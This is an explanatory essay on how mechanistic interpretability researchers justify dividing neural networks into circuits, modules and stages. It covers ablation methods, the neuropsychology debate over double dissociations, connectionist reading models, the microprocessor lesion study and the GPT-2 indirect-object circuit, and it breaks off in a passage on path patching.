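# Circuits, modules and stages in neural networks: how interpretability researchers justify dividing a network into parts

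## How a network is divided into parts and tested

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies how trained neural networks compute their outputs. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, which an automatic training procedure sets by correcting the network's errors on examples. Engineers choose the design and the training procedure, but they do not write the steps by which the network translates a sentence or adds two numbers, and they usually do not know what those steps are. Researchers who want to recover the steps nearly always begin by dividing the network into parts: circuits that carry out a task, modules dedicated to a kind of work, or stages that follow one another through the layers.

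Neuropsychologists worked this way long before, inferring the parts of the mind from what patients could and could not do after brain damage. Critics replied that a system without any such parts might produce the same pattern, and they called the neuropsychologists' diagrams of labelled boxes "boxology". As the philosophers Kästner and Crook point out in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, people who study artificial networks know every connection weight and can run any experiment they like, with complete access to its causal consequences. This gives them an advantage over neuropsychologists, but it may not settle which parts a network has.

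### The transformer

Most of the experiments concern the transformer, the design behind modern language models. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream at that token's position. The residual stream is a running total that every layer reads from and adds to. A component's activation is the number or vector it produces on a given input.

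Each layer contains attention heads and a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP. Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head computes a query vector and compares it with the key vectors from that position and every earlier one. The better a key matches the query, the more of the corresponding value vector the head copies into the stream. The MLP then works within each position separately. It maps the stream vector linearly onto a larger set of neurons, applies a nonlinear function to each neuron's value, and maps the result linearly back to the stream's size. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the heads as routers between streams and the MLPs as the place where the network processes and enriches what the heads have gathered. It also notes that a head can use only what earlier layers have written. A head in layer 3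 may therefore have to compute something that another position's stream won't contain until a later layer, so the network can end up doing the same work twice.

Every component adds its output to the stream, so the stream after layer ℓ is a plain sum, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write out as

h_ℓ = h_0 + (Attn_1 + MLP_1) + (Attn_2 + MLP_2) + … + (Attn_ℓ + MLP_ℓ)

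Here h_0 is the vector for the token itself, and each Attn term is a sum over that layer's heads. The formula leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step that, for any one input, amounts roughly to reweighting the terms. Transformers are attractive to take apart because this sum lets researchers list what each head and each MLP contributed. But later terms depend on earlier ones. The network computes Attn_5 from a stream that already contains the outputs of layers 1 to 4, so removing an early term also changes the later ones.

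The number of parts depends on how finely researchers divide the network. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) studied five language models with roughly two to four billion weights each. They counted between 234 and 1,188 heads and MLP blocks per model, and between 229,376 and 350,208 MLP neurons.

### Parts that training produces

Engineers specify a network's heads, neurons and layers, but training does not necessarily give each of them a single function. Kästner and Crook distinguish the architecture that programmers specify from the structure that emerges in training. Their example of emergent structure is a curve detector in the image classifier InceptionV1, a group of neurons across five early layers with about 50,000 weights.

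Chris Olah and colleagues found the curve-detecting circuit by synthesising the image that most excites each neuron, sorting the neurons into families, and tracing the connections of the curve-sensitive ones back to the input. They confirmed that the neurons respond to curves in natural photographs, then used synthetic curves that varied in colour and fill to rule out the possibility that the neurons respond only to certain curved objects. Finally, one of the team set the weights of a network by hand, following the description of the circuit, and its responses closely resembled the original's. Rebuilding a part from its description is a severe test, and few claims about language models have passed anything like it. The result supports the description of how these neurons detect curves, but it does not rule out that the network also uses them for something else.

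Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that networks do not naturally decompose into their architectural components. Single neurons and attention heads respond to several unrelated things, and some representations seem to extend over several layers. *Beyond Components* (2025) split one attention head's weight matrices mathematically into independent directions and found that they carried out different functions: one separated meanings, another picked out salient entities, and a third handled the start of a sequence. Many researchers therefore look for features, which are directions in activation space that each stand for one property, or for subspaces, which are sets of directions that may cut across all the neurons.

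Researchers have to choose the unit of analysis before they start, which is a problem because a neuron-by-neuron search will miss anything the network encodes in a subspace that does not line up with individual neurons. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) calls analyses built on the wrong units doomed.

### Circuits, modules and stages

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers claim carries out a specified task. Barez and colleagues formally represent the computation as a graph, with components or features as nodes and flows of information as arrows, and define a circuit as any subgraph whose members jointly contribute to a particular behaviour. In practice, researchers specify the behaviour as a set of prompts and test whether the circuit alone recovers the full network's performance on them, which is one way to measure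 the circuit's faithfulness. A module is a group of components dedicated to one kind of work and largely independent of the rest. A stage is a range of layers that completes one step of processing before the next begins.

Saying that a network has a circuit, a module or a stage makes a different claim in each case, as a restaurant kitchen shows. The circuit for fish soup is the cook who fillets the fish, the cook who makes the stock, and the passing of pans between them. Both cooks may also make six other dishes. The pastry section is a module if it makes the desserts, makes little else, and would work much as usual if the grill broke down. Preparation is a stage if all the chopping is finished before any cooking starts. A kitchen where four cooks share every job has a circuit for fish soup but no modules. Another kitchen may have a pastry module but no stages, because the cakes go into the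 oven while someone is still peeling potatoes.

Herbert Simon, the economist and cognitive scientist, gave "largely independent" a more exact sense in 1962. He called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions within its parts are much stronger than those between them, though the latter are not zero. An example is a building sealed off from the weather, with well-insulated rooms divided into cubicles by thin partitions. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, the cubicles within each room reach the same temperature after some hours, though the rooms still differ. After some days the whole building is at one temperature. During the first hours, each room settles almost as if the others did not exist. Over the following days, the other rooms affect it only in the aggregate, so one thermometer per room is enough to track the changes. In a table of the rates of heat flow between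 every pair of cubicles, with cubicles from the same room listed side by side, the large numbers form square blocks along the diagonal. Simon thought that very few conceivable systems are nearly decomposable but that a great many natural ones are.

A transformer's architecture defines its layers but gives no reason to assume that the trained network contains isolated modules. Li and Subramani note that all components write into one shared stream, so any component can influence any later one, whether or not their layers are adjacent. If isolated modules exist, they formed during training, and researchers have to measure how isolated they are.

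In *Discovering Complexity*, the philosophers Bechtel and Richardson identify two strategies that biologists have used to find the parts of a system. Decomposition breaks what the system does into simpler sub-functions, and localization assigns each sub-function to a physical part. Bechtel and Richardson regard both as useful but fallible heuristics, and the two can fail separately. In an example from He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), a cash register adds by working through the digits from the right and carrying. That decomposition could be correct even if no separate part of the machine did the carrying. Silberstein and Chemero, in *Constraints on localization and decomposition as explanatory strategies in the biological sciences*, argue that systems neuroscience already contains good explanations that violate both strategies. If so, researchers shouldn't count on the strategies working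 for artificial networks either.

Sharkey and colleagues describe reverse engineering as decomposing the network, describing what each component does, and validating those descriptions. When validation fails, either the description or the division was wrong, but researchers cannot tell which from the failure alone.

### Ablation

Researchers mostly validate a division by ablation, which means replacing a component's activation with another value and observing what the network does without it. The result depends heavily on the replacement value. Zero ablation uses zero, and mean ablation uses the component's average activation over some set of inputs. Counterfactual ablation, also called activation patching, uses the component's activation on a matched input. Ideally, the original and matched inputs form a minimal pair, meaning they differ only in one detail that changes the correct answer.

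Suppose a toy network has two components, a and b, and outputs 3a + b. On the original input, a = 2 and b = 1, so the output is 7. On the matched input, a = 0 and b = 1. The table shows how much the output falls when one component is ablated in the original run. The mean is taken over only these two inputs.

| Replacement | Cost of ablating a | Cost of ablating b |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 6 | 1 |
| Mean (a = 1, b = 1) | 3 | 0 |
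| Value from the matched input (a = 0, b = 1) | 6 | 0 |

Zeroing b lowers the output from 7 to 6, so b contributes to it. Patching b changes nothing, because b has the same value on both inputs. A researcher who zeroes components will therefore include both a and b in the diagram, while one who patches them will include only a. Neither is mistaken, because zeroing measures what b adds to the output, while patching measures what b adds to the difference between the outputs on these two inputs. If the inputs had differed in b instead of a, patching would have detected b and missed a. Similarly, when both prompts are in English, patching will miss a language model component that only registers that the text is English.

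The toy example has no later components for an ablation to disrupt. In a real transformer, setting a component's output to zero may give later layers a value they never received in training. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) separate two ways in which an ablation does damage. Deletion removes information that the network was using. Spoofing inserts misleading information, so that later layers treat the input as a different one or produce incoherent activations. Only the damage from deletion measures the component's importance. To isolate it, Li and Janson search for the constant replacement that hurts performance least, and attribute to spoofing any further damage from zero, mean or randomly drawn replacements.

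They tested GPT-2 small, an early language model, on sentences in which Mary and John go to a shop, Mary gives away an apple, and the model has to supply "John". For the median component, the least harmful constant did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. By that measure, most of the damage recorded under zero ablation is an artefact of using zero. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found that, under zero ablation, the extracted part of the network had to include more components to keep performing well.

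Counterfactual ablation suffers less from spoofing because a well-matched prompt yields activations that are consistent with the rest of the network's activations. However, a person has to design the matching prompt. For a sentence about Mary and John, they can swap the names. A broad ability may have no suitable matching prompt, and if it does, the person who designs the prompt has to decide in advance which difference matters.

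### Three strengths of claim

When researchers say a network has a certain part, they may mean any of three things, and each requires very different evidence.

The most modest claim is that the division is a useful summary. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, think researchers should aim for this. They reject the search for one true decomposition and would judge a division by how well it serves causal understanding, prediction and intervention, so the best division may depend on the purpose. This is a sensible standard for an engineer, but it also means that two quite different diagrams of the same network can both pass.

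A stronger claim is that the parts have selective causal effects: ablate this one and this task suffers while others are spared. Importance to a task is not enough for that, as Li and Subramani's experiments make plain. They took six tasks, from addition to science questions, and scored every component on 1,000 examples of each by a fast estimate of its patching effect. A task's circuit was whatever appeared among the top 10% of components in at least half the examples. They then zeroed each circuit and measured accuracy on all the tasks. For most tasks, removing a circuit of heads and MLP blocks did more harm than removing a random set of the same size and make-up, so the circuits mattered. But under their main scoring method, a task lost on average only 0.7 percentage points more accuracy from the removal of its own circuit than from the removal of another task's. With circuits of individual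 neurons the gap was 29.4 points. (Mean ablation led to the same conclusions.)

The strongest claim is that the network is organised into these parts in something like Simon's sense, with much interaction within each part and little between parts. Selective effects do not establish this. Li and Subramani's neuron circuits had selective effects, yet typically only 3.9% of the neurons that mattered on a single example belonged to the circuit for the whole task, compared with 88.6% for heads and MLP blocks. A set of neurons that changes so much from one example to the next is hard to regard as a lasting part of the network. The heads and MLP blocks do recur across examples, but they also recur across tasks. In one of the models, Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to all six circuits, 14 of them MLP blocks, and Li and Subramani suggest that these may be general-purpose components that the network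 reuses for every task. If so, the overlap is not a defect of the method, and at the scale of heads and MLP blocks the network appears to have little division of labour between tasks.

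## From selective damage to separate parts: the inference and the boxology warning

Zeroing one of Li and Subramani's neuron circuits reduced performance on its own task far more than on the others. Neuropsychologists argued for decades about whether similarly selective impairments in brain-damaged patients reveal separate parts. In the process, they developed a standard form of evidence, the double dissociation, and most of the objections to it.

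### Boxes and arrows

Cognitive neuropsychology took shape in the 1960s as a way to study the normal mind. Its early models were diagrams in which each box stood for a store or a process and each arrow for a route between two boxes. To explain a patient's difficulties, researchers looked for the box or arrow whose loss would produce them.

Patients could also prove a diagram wrong. In the dominant model of memory at the time, information reached long-term memory only through short-term memory. The patient HM fitted this model. After surgeons removed parts of his medial temporal lobes, he could still repeat six digits but could not commit new events to memory. *Double Dissociation* (2010), by the philosopher Martin Davies, describes another patient, KF, whose case contradicted the model. After a severe head injury, KF could recall only the first of two digits, yet committed new material to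 long-term memory normally. When Elizabeth Warrington described the case to Tim Shallice, he told her it was theoretically impossible. Psychologists then moved towards models with a route into long-term memory that bypasses the short-term store.

So the diagrams could be refuted, but Mark Seidenberg, a psychologist who built computer models of reading, complained in 1988 that they were too vague. They didn't specify how each box represented and used its knowledge, so nobody could turn a diagram into a program and check whether the program would make the same errors as a patient. Davies accepts that a box-and-arrow diagram is at most the outline of an explanation.

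A deeper complaint is that the boxes may not exist. In *The folly of boxology*, Beck and Clevenger (2017) raised it against the claim that vision is cognitively impenetrable, meaning that what people know or expect does not alter what they see. They argued that asking whether vision is penetrable presupposes a mind built in discrete stages, for which they found no support in neural data. If there is no border between seeing and thinking, it makes little sense to ask whether knowledge crosses it.

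Modellers could answer Seidenberg's complaint by specifying what happens inside each box, as Max Coltheart and his colleagues did when they turned their diagram of reading into a working program. That doesn't answer Beck and Clevenger's complaint, because a fully specified program may still have boxes that don't match separate parts of the brain. Artificial networks raise a similar problem, since the weights specify the whole computation but the borders researchers draw among them may still be the researchers' own invention.

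### The argument from two patients

A single patient who fails at one task but manages another is weak evidence that the tasks depend on separate parts. A damaged knee may prevent someone from running but not walking, even though both use the knee. Hans-Lukas Teuber, who introduced the term "double dissociation" in 1955, discussed damage to the temporal lobes that impairs the ability to tell things apart by sight but not by touch. He recognised that both abilities might depend on the same tissue, with the visual one more easily disrupted. He therefore asked for a second patient, with damage somewhere else, who showed the reverse pattern. Cognitive neuropsychologists later dropped the requirement that the damage be in different places, because they were studying how the mind is organised rather than where its functions are located in the brain.

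The best-known examples come from reading. Bullinaria's *Connectionist Neuropsychology* (2005) describes two patients. KT read 100% of regular words and non-words correctly but only 47% of irregular words. WB read 90% of real words but could not read even the simplest non-words.

A regular word such as "mint" follows the usual letter-to-sound rules. An irregular word such as "pint" breaks them, so the reader has to know the word. A non-word such as "slint" is unfamiliar, so the reader has to sound it out. In the dual-route model of reading, one route looks up whole words and the other applies the rules. Someone who lost the look-up route would still read "mint" and "slint" but would pronounce "pint" to rhyme with "mint", much as KT did. Someone who lost the rules would read familiar words but fail on "slint", like WB.

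### What the inference takes for granted

To infer two separate routes from KT and WB, a researcher has to assume that the damage was local and left everything else working normally. The researcher also has to assume that the two tasks don't draw on a single resource in different ways, that a system without modules couldn't show the same pattern, and that the researcher's categories, here irregular words and non-words, match divisions in the system itself. There are problems with all of these assumptions.

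Coltheart calls the assumption about local damage "subtractivity", meaning that brain damage can remove boxes and arrows but cannot add new ones. Davies points out that a patient who finds a workaround does not violate it, because the workaround may only use intact parts in a new way. Interaction between parts makes the inference harder. Martha Farah's 1994 critique of what she called the locality assumption concerned inference from "an interactive brain". When parts interact continuously, the loss of one changes the signals that reach the others, and an undamaged part may start to behave abnormally. The patient's errors then do not directly identify the missing part. Li and Janson's "spoofing" is a version of this problem in transformers, where an ablated component feeds later layers a misleading value.

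Shallice explored the possibility of a single resource in detail. Suppose one mechanism performs two tasks. Task I withstands moderate damage and then collapses, while Task II declines steadily. Two patients with different amounts of damage might score as follows (the numbers are invented):

| | Task I | Task II |
|---|---|---|
| Patient A, moderate damage | 95% | 70% |
| Patient B, severe damage | 5% | 20% |

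Patient A does better on Task I than on Task II, and patient B does the reverse. This looks like a double dissociation, but there is only one mechanism. Shallice calls this a resource artefact. Comparing the two patients on each task reveals the artefact, because A does better than B on both.

To fix this, he requires that A do better than B on Task I and B do better than A on Task II. One shared resource cannot produce that pattern. If A does better on Task I, A must have more of the resource left, and having more never makes performance worse, so A cannot do worse than B on Task II. KT and WB meet this requirement because KT was far better with non-words and WB was far better with irregular words, provided that WB's 90% for real words held roughly for the irregular ones too.

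Passing the test rules out a single resource, but two components that both serve both tasks can still produce the crossover if each task relies more on a different one. Chater, in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?* (2003), imagines one athlete with blisters from throwing the javelin and another with blisters from putting the shot. Nearly the whole motor system serves both events, but each athlete can still compete in the other's event because the two grips press on different parts of the hand.

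Chater also describes a case in which neither task relies more on either component. Someone who injures their right hand can still pick fruit with the left, but can't write on a blackboard with it. Someone who injures their legs can still write while sitting on a chair, but can't pick fruit. Both activities normally use the legs and the right hand, and each injury spares one of them only because that activity can also be done without the injured part.

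Some systems without relevant modules still produce double dissociations. Shallice's example, from 1988, is a pair of patients with blind spots in different parts of the visual field. One sees perfectly at 9 degrees from the centre of gaze but not at 15, and the other has the reverse problem. The cells for 9 and 15 degrees belong to one continuous map, so it would be odd to call them separate subsystems. Shallice listed other possible examples, including overlapping processing regions and coupled systems. The same year, John Dunn and Kim Kirsner showed that the inference from double dissociation to modules is not justified in general.

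Chater illustrates the problem with the researcher's categories by asking what we would conclude about digestion if we knew only about allergies. One person can eat peanuts but not prawns, and another can eat prawns but not peanuts, so a researcher might infer that each food has its own digestive system. Peanuts and prawns are separate items on a menu, but the same system digests both, apart from some subtle differences in chemistry. This objection is harder to guard against than the others because, although a researcher can measure the amount of damage and choose a stricter statistical test, they have to pick the tasks before knowing how the system divides its work.

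### Double dissociations in networks without modules

A sceptic could reply to these objections that allergies and blind spots are very different from reading. Plaut (1995), in *Double dissociation without modularity*, applied the argument to reading, using a small artificial network of the kind psychologists call connectionist. The patients he considered were PW, who read 67% of concrete words but only 13% of abstract ones, and CAV, who read 55% of abstract words and 36% of concrete ones.

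The network pronounced words by way of their meanings, each represented as a pattern over 98 semantic features. Every word was processed by two pathways. A forward pathway ran from the letters through a layer of intermediate ("hidden") units and gave a first approximation to the meaning. A loop between the semantic features and a layer of "clean-up" units then pulled the approximation towards the exact pattern. Modellers call this an attractor network because its activity settles into patterns it has learned.

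Removing 20% of the connections from the letters to the hidden units severely impaired abstract words and left concrete words relatively intact. Removing 70% of the clean-up connections harmed concrete words more than abstract ones. According to Plaut, concrete words have more semantic features, and more of their features occur together, so during training the network developed stronger attractors for them and came to rely more on clean-up. Abstract words have fewer features and depended more on the forward pathway. The network is a working model of the pattern in Chater's javelin and shot put example.

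Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, stress Plaut's further finding that random damage to either pathway alone could cause either deficit, depending on which connections were lost. They asked whether this would still happen in a network with less room for specialised parts. Their network had 51 letter units, 113 semantic features and no hidden units. It had only two sets of connections, one from letters to features and one linking every feature to every other.

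They trained ten such networks on 80 words, 60 concrete and 20 abstract, each from different random starting weights. They stopped training when the networks did equally well on both kinds of word, then copied each network ten times to make 100 simulated patients. In each patient they randomly removed between 10% and 80% of the connections in one set, in steps of ten percentage points. They measured error as the distance between the pattern of features the network produced and the correct pattern.

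When Malharin and colleagues removed connections from letters to features, most networks did worse on abstract words, but at every level of damage some did worse on concrete words. Damage to a single set of connections had therefore produced both kinds of disproportionate deficit. When they removed connections among the features, the networks almost always did worse on concrete words, apart from a few borderline cases after light damage. They took this as a sign that even the flattest network they could devise was partly modular, having developed a division of labour in which the feature-to-feature connections specialised in concrete meanings.

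Their criterion for a double dissociation is very weak, though. They count one if, at some level of damage, at least one network has a larger error on concrete words and at least one has a larger error on abstract words. They set no minimum size for the difference, and a network need not still handle either kind of word well. Among 100 networks with randomly chosen damage, chance variation will often give a few the less common pattern. The error measure is also biased, because it adds up mistakes over all 113 features. If activity dies away, a concrete word with many features shows a larger error than an abstract word with few. Malharin and colleagues reply that neuropsychologists routinely accept disproportionate impairments as evidence of selective ones. That is true, but it is as much a reason to doubt the clinical practice as to accept the simulation. Nothing in the simulation results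 resembles KT, who read every regular word and failed on half of the irregular ones.

Plunkett and Bandelow (2006) set a stricter standard. Davies reports that they trained a network with a single route to form plurals and past tenses, then damaged copies of it in 13,720 ways, each time removing a random 1% of the connections. Their most stringent definition of a dissociation required a network to keep at least 95% of its original performance on one category and fall to 50% or less on the other. In 126 of the damaged networks, regular verbs survived and irregular verbs did not, while one network showed the reverse. These results show that a double dissociation does not logically require two routes, although the imbalance between 126 and one will matter later.

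### Small networks and confounded categories

Bullinaria and Chater had argued in 1995 that results like these would disappear in larger networks. In their view, a network that spreads its processing over enough units can show only single dissociations, with regular items surviving more damage than irregular ones.

Their reasoning starts from how such a network learns. Each output unit adds up its weighted inputs, and the answer counts as correct if the total is far enough on the right side of zero. Bullinaria set the threshold at 2.2 in either direction. Training a network on "dint" also improves its reading of "tint", because the two words need similar changes to the weights, while training on "pint" makes its reading of "tint" worse. Regular items reinforce one another in this way, so their totals end up far beyond the threshold, while those of irregular items end up closer to it.

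If damage leaves only a fraction α of the contributions to each total, and those contributions are many and small, every total shrinks to roughly α times its old value. Suppose a regular item has a total of 10, an irregular item has a total of 4, and an item fails when its total drops below 2.2. The irregular item then fails once α drops below 0.55, and the regular item once α drops below 0.22. More damage never reverses this order. In Bullinaria and Chater's simulations, removing hidden units, removing connections, scaling down all the weights and adding random noise all gave very similar results.

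The reasoning fails when single contributions are large, because removing one can then ruin a regular item and leave an irregular one unharmed. Bullinaria compared each contribution with the total it feeds into. In a network with 30 hidden units, many contributions were larger than the total, since positive and negative contributions partly cancel. In a network with 100 hidden units, very few contributions were that large. He concluded that modellers may need tens or even hundreds of times the minimum number of hidden units to avoid what he calls small-scale artefacts. Some early demonstrations of double dissociation in networks had depended on individual neurons acting, in effect, as modules.

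This criticism seems to apply to Malharin and colleagues' network. A word of three or four letters activates only three or four of its letter units, so each connection from a letter carries a large share of the input to a feature. Input from the other features is spread over more of the connections among the 113 features, and when those connections were damaged, the networks varied less and the double dissociation almost disappeared. Bullinaria and Chater would expect this contrast, though only a larger version of the network could confirm the explanation. Plaut's network was also small, with ten units in each hidden and clean-up layer.

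Bullinaria has a different answer to Plaut's main result, in which damage in two places caused opposite deficits. He says the two pathways contributed to different degrees to the two kinds of word, so the only real disagreement is over whether to call them modules, and he would prefer modellers to avoid the word. This is a fair reply, but it concedes a lot. If a module can be any set of connections that matters somewhat more for one task than for another, we learn very little about how the network is organised from finding one.

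He also found an exception to his rule. Frequency can compensate for irregularity, because networks learn frequent items sooner and retain them longer under damage. Virginia Marchman had reported in 1993 that damage to her past-tense network harmed regular verbs more than irregular ones, contrary to Bullinaria and Chater's prediction. But she had presented irregular verbs up to 15 times as often as regular ones, and Bullinaria regards her finding as an effect of frequency rather than regularity.

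To explore this, he trained a network with 100 hidden units on 200 regular and 20 irregular items and varied how often the irregular ones appeared. When they appeared about 30 times as often as the regular ones, the network lost mostly regular items under light damage and mostly irregular ones under heavy damage. This switch happened at different levels of damage depending on whether he removed hidden units or connections. By combining the two types of damage in the right amounts, he obtained the full crossover that Shallice's test requires from a large network with no modules.

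That took careful balancing, and Bullinaria asks whether it could happen in real life. It might in language, because irregular words that people rarely use tend to disappear or become regular, so the ones that survive are mostly common. A researcher who sorts words into regular and irregular therefore also sorts them, without meaning to, into rarer and more common.

### Evidence, not proof

Davies argues that such simulations refute a rule that careful neuropsychologists never followed, that a double dissociation proves there are separate parts. Teuber wrote that double dissociation was needed for "conclusive proof", but by 1968 other neuropsychologists were pointing out that the conclusion does not follow with logical certainty. Davies regards the argument as inference to the best explanation, the ordinary scientific practice of comparing the available theories and choosing the one that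 best accounts for all the evidence. When the only candidates were box-and-arrow diagrams, researchers chose one with separate boxes for the two tasks almost by default. Connectionist models mattered because they offered serious alternatives.

He uses Bayes' theorem to show how the evidence should count. Let T₂ be the theory that there are two routes, T₁ the theory that there is one, and DD the double dissociation. Then

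P(T₂ | DD) / P(T₁ | DD) = [P(DD | T₂) / P(DD | T₁)] × [P(T₂) / P(T₁)]

The last fraction gives the odds before anyone saw the patients, and the fraction before it measures how much the evidence from the patients should change those odds. From Plunkett and Bandelow's results, Davies estimates P(DD | T₁) at about 1.3 in a million, the chance that two damaged networks picked at random would be one of the 126 and the single opposite case. Estimating P(DD | T₂) would require damaging a two-route network in the same way. If that probability were one in ten thousand, the double dissociation would multiply the odds in favour of two routes by about 77. A researcher who started with odds of 1,000 to 1 against two routes would still favour a single route.

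The calculation is sound for two patients picked at random, but neuropsychologists do not pick patients that way. Brown (2014), in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, imagines a neuropsychologist who collects a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows and selects the few with a specific fault in their video output. Someone who searches through thousands of patients may well find the one-in-13,720 case and publish only that one. Plaut had a similar worry about single-case studies, because equal amounts of damage to his network had very different effects.

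Plunkett and Bandelow suggest that counting how often each single dissociation occurs is a better test. Their single-route network lost irregular verbs more than a hundred times as often as regular ones, whereas they would expect a more even balance from a network with two routes. Clinicians can rarely count like this because they do not choose their patients' injuries, but researchers who ablate artificial networks can. These researchers can learn much more from their full set of results than from the two most striking cases.

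Interpretability researchers also know where each ablation took place. Cognitive neuropsychologists removed location from the definition of a double dissociation, but Davies argues that it can strengthen the evidence. If damage in one place always impairs one task and damage elsewhere impairs the other, random scatter within a single mechanism becomes a less likely explanation. Evidence about location would not have ruled out Plaut's network, where the two pathways were in different places but both processed every word.

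The debate over KT and WB shows what this kind of evidence achieved in practice. In 1989, Seidenberg and James McClelland trained a single network on 2,897 words, and it pronounced more than 97% of them correctly, including both regular and irregular words. This counted against the claim that no single mechanism could do both, although the network read non-words less well than people do. Plaut and colleagues fixed most of that weakness in 1996. When Bullinaria damaged his own single-route reading networks, they made errors like KT's, including the tendency to make irregular words sound regular, but they did not reproduce WB's pattern. Chater argues that a single dissociation such as WB's can be a powerful constraint when a whole class of models cannot reproduce it. In this case, WB's pattern alone provided most of the constraint, and pairing him with KT added little.

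The model developed by Seidenberg, Plaut and their colleagues also has two routes, one direct and one through meaning. But its direct route handles irregular words too, and the two routes come to share that work during learning. If the route through meaning is then lost, the direct route is weaker than it would have been had it learned alone. Coltheart's model explains KT's impairment by the loss of a part dedicated to whole words, while this model explains it by the loss of the route through meaning, which the direct route had come to depend on. The two models have similar diagrams but assign different functions to the boxes, and decades of work with patients have not settled which account is right.

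### The Donkey Kong transistor

Neuropsychologists could blame some of this on poor access. Patients are scarce, their injuries are untidy, and nobody recorded how their brains worked before the injury. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, avoided these problems by applying the methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and the Atari video game system. They had a simulation accurate to every wire and transistor, and engineers understand the chip completely.

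They chose three games as the behaviours: *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. They forced the transistors permanently on, one at a time, and checked whether the processor still drew each game's first frame.

| Games that failed to start | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

(The counts add up to 3,511, one more than the 3,510 transistors Jonas and Kording report.) The transistors carry out simple functions such as addition, and none is specialised for a game. Jonas and Kording therefore call it "grossly misleading" to conclude, as a neuropsychologist might, that some of the 186 are *Donkey Kong* transistors and others are *Space Invaders* transistors. If losing a transistor stops one game from starting but not another, probably only the first game needed that transistor's function while loading.

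The chip does have modules, including an arithmetic unit, an instruction decoder and a set of registers that hold intermediate values. In Plaut's network, by contrast, a researcher making the inference would have identified modules that did not exist. A researcher who concluded that the processor has separate parts would be right, but would draw the borders in the wrong places because the games do not correspond to the parts.

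Measuring activity instead of causing damage did not solve the problem. Some transistors responded strongly to the brightness of the most recently displayed pixel, as a neuron in the visual system might. But Jonas and Kording knew that the ones they examined had no direct connection with the pixel's brightness.

In the lesion experiment, forcing a transistor on removes its contribution but also feeds a constant false signal to the rest of the circuit. Zero ablation can be criticized for the same reason. Jonas and Kording also admit that games are a poor choice of task, and say the results would have meant more if they could have made the processor repeat a single mathematical operation. *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, an article from the Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute, contrasts the games with an experiment on zebrafish larvae. Researchers moved a striped pattern beneath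 the fish to make them swim against an apparent current, and watched which neurons changed their activity.

But designing a task that isolates one part requires some idea of what the parts are. Jonas and Kording say they could have searched for adders if they had known that processors contain them. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) argues that the experiment had all the data it needed and failed mainly because it lacked a prior theory of which structures perform which computations.

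When Jonas presented the work at a workshop, some neuroscientists said they had had the same idea years before, and others accused him of attacking a straw man. Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* (2016) collected several reactions. Anthony Zador of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory thought the paper made explicit what most thoughtful people already believed. Terrence Sejnowski of the Salk Institute called the comparison between brains and microprocessors "provocative, but misleading". Brains behave variably, he said, and have spare circuits that can take over when others fail. They also have no separate software and evolved instead of coming from a small design team, so methods suited to one should not be expected to work on the other.

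Jonas and Kording accept that a brain is not a processor, and warn against generalising too freely from one to the other. *Predictive coding and stochastic resonance as fundamental principles of auditory perception* (2022), a review of hearing research, grants the point but still defends the experiment, arguing that researchers should try their methods on a system they already understand. This seems right, at least for lesions. The spare circuits that Sejnowski mentions make damage harder to interpret, because removing an important part may cause no deficit. If lesions mislead researchers on a chip without spare circuits, they are unlikely to be easier to interpret in a brain.

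His other objections are much weaker when applied to a trained neural network. There too, the weights are both the program and the machinery, and they come from training instead of a design team. Unlike Jonas and Kording, researchers who study such a network have no textbook that lists its adders and registers.

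## Circuits: components said to perform a task

Researchers usually begin with something the network can do and search for the components that do it. The idea goes back to *Zoom In* (2020), in which Olah and colleagues treated a network as a set of understandable features joined into small algorithms. Researchers who applied the idea to language models mostly used whole attention heads and MLP blocks instead of features, though some have since returned to features.

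### The network as a graph

A computational graph has a node for each component and an edge wherever one component's output feeds into another's input. Because the components of a transformer read from and write to one shared stream, each has an edge to every later one. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues counted 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small, which has only 144 attention heads (*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2023). A circuit is a subgraph made up of some of these nodes and edges.

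To run a circuit, researchers run the whole network and ablate everything outside the circuit. The output therefore depends both on what the circuit's members compute and on the information in the replacement values. If those values are averages over sentences in which the next word should be a name, they already indicate that a name comes next, so the circuit doesn't have to compute this.

### The indirect-object circuit

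The best-known example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), in which Wang, Variengien and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences about two people. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should supply "Mary", the indirect object. A person could solve this by listing the names, crossing out the one that appears twice and giving the other. Li and Janson later compared kinds of ablation on the same task.

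They measured performance by the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus that of the repeated name. A logit is the raw score the network gives a possible next token before it turns the scores into probabilities. The difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

For comparison, they replaced the names in each sentence with three unrelated ones, as in "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". Only the names differ, but the two sentences are not quite a minimal pair because the altered one has no single right answer. They used mean ablation, averaging activations over altered sentences built on the same template, which removes the information about which name occurs twice and keeps the grammar.

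Ordinary activation patching could not tell them how the heads were connected. If a researcher patches one head, everything downstream changes, and the effect on the output may have travelled through any number of other heads. They therefore introduced path patching, which measures the effect of a sending head on one chosen receiver:

1. Run the network on the original and the altered sentence and store all the activations.
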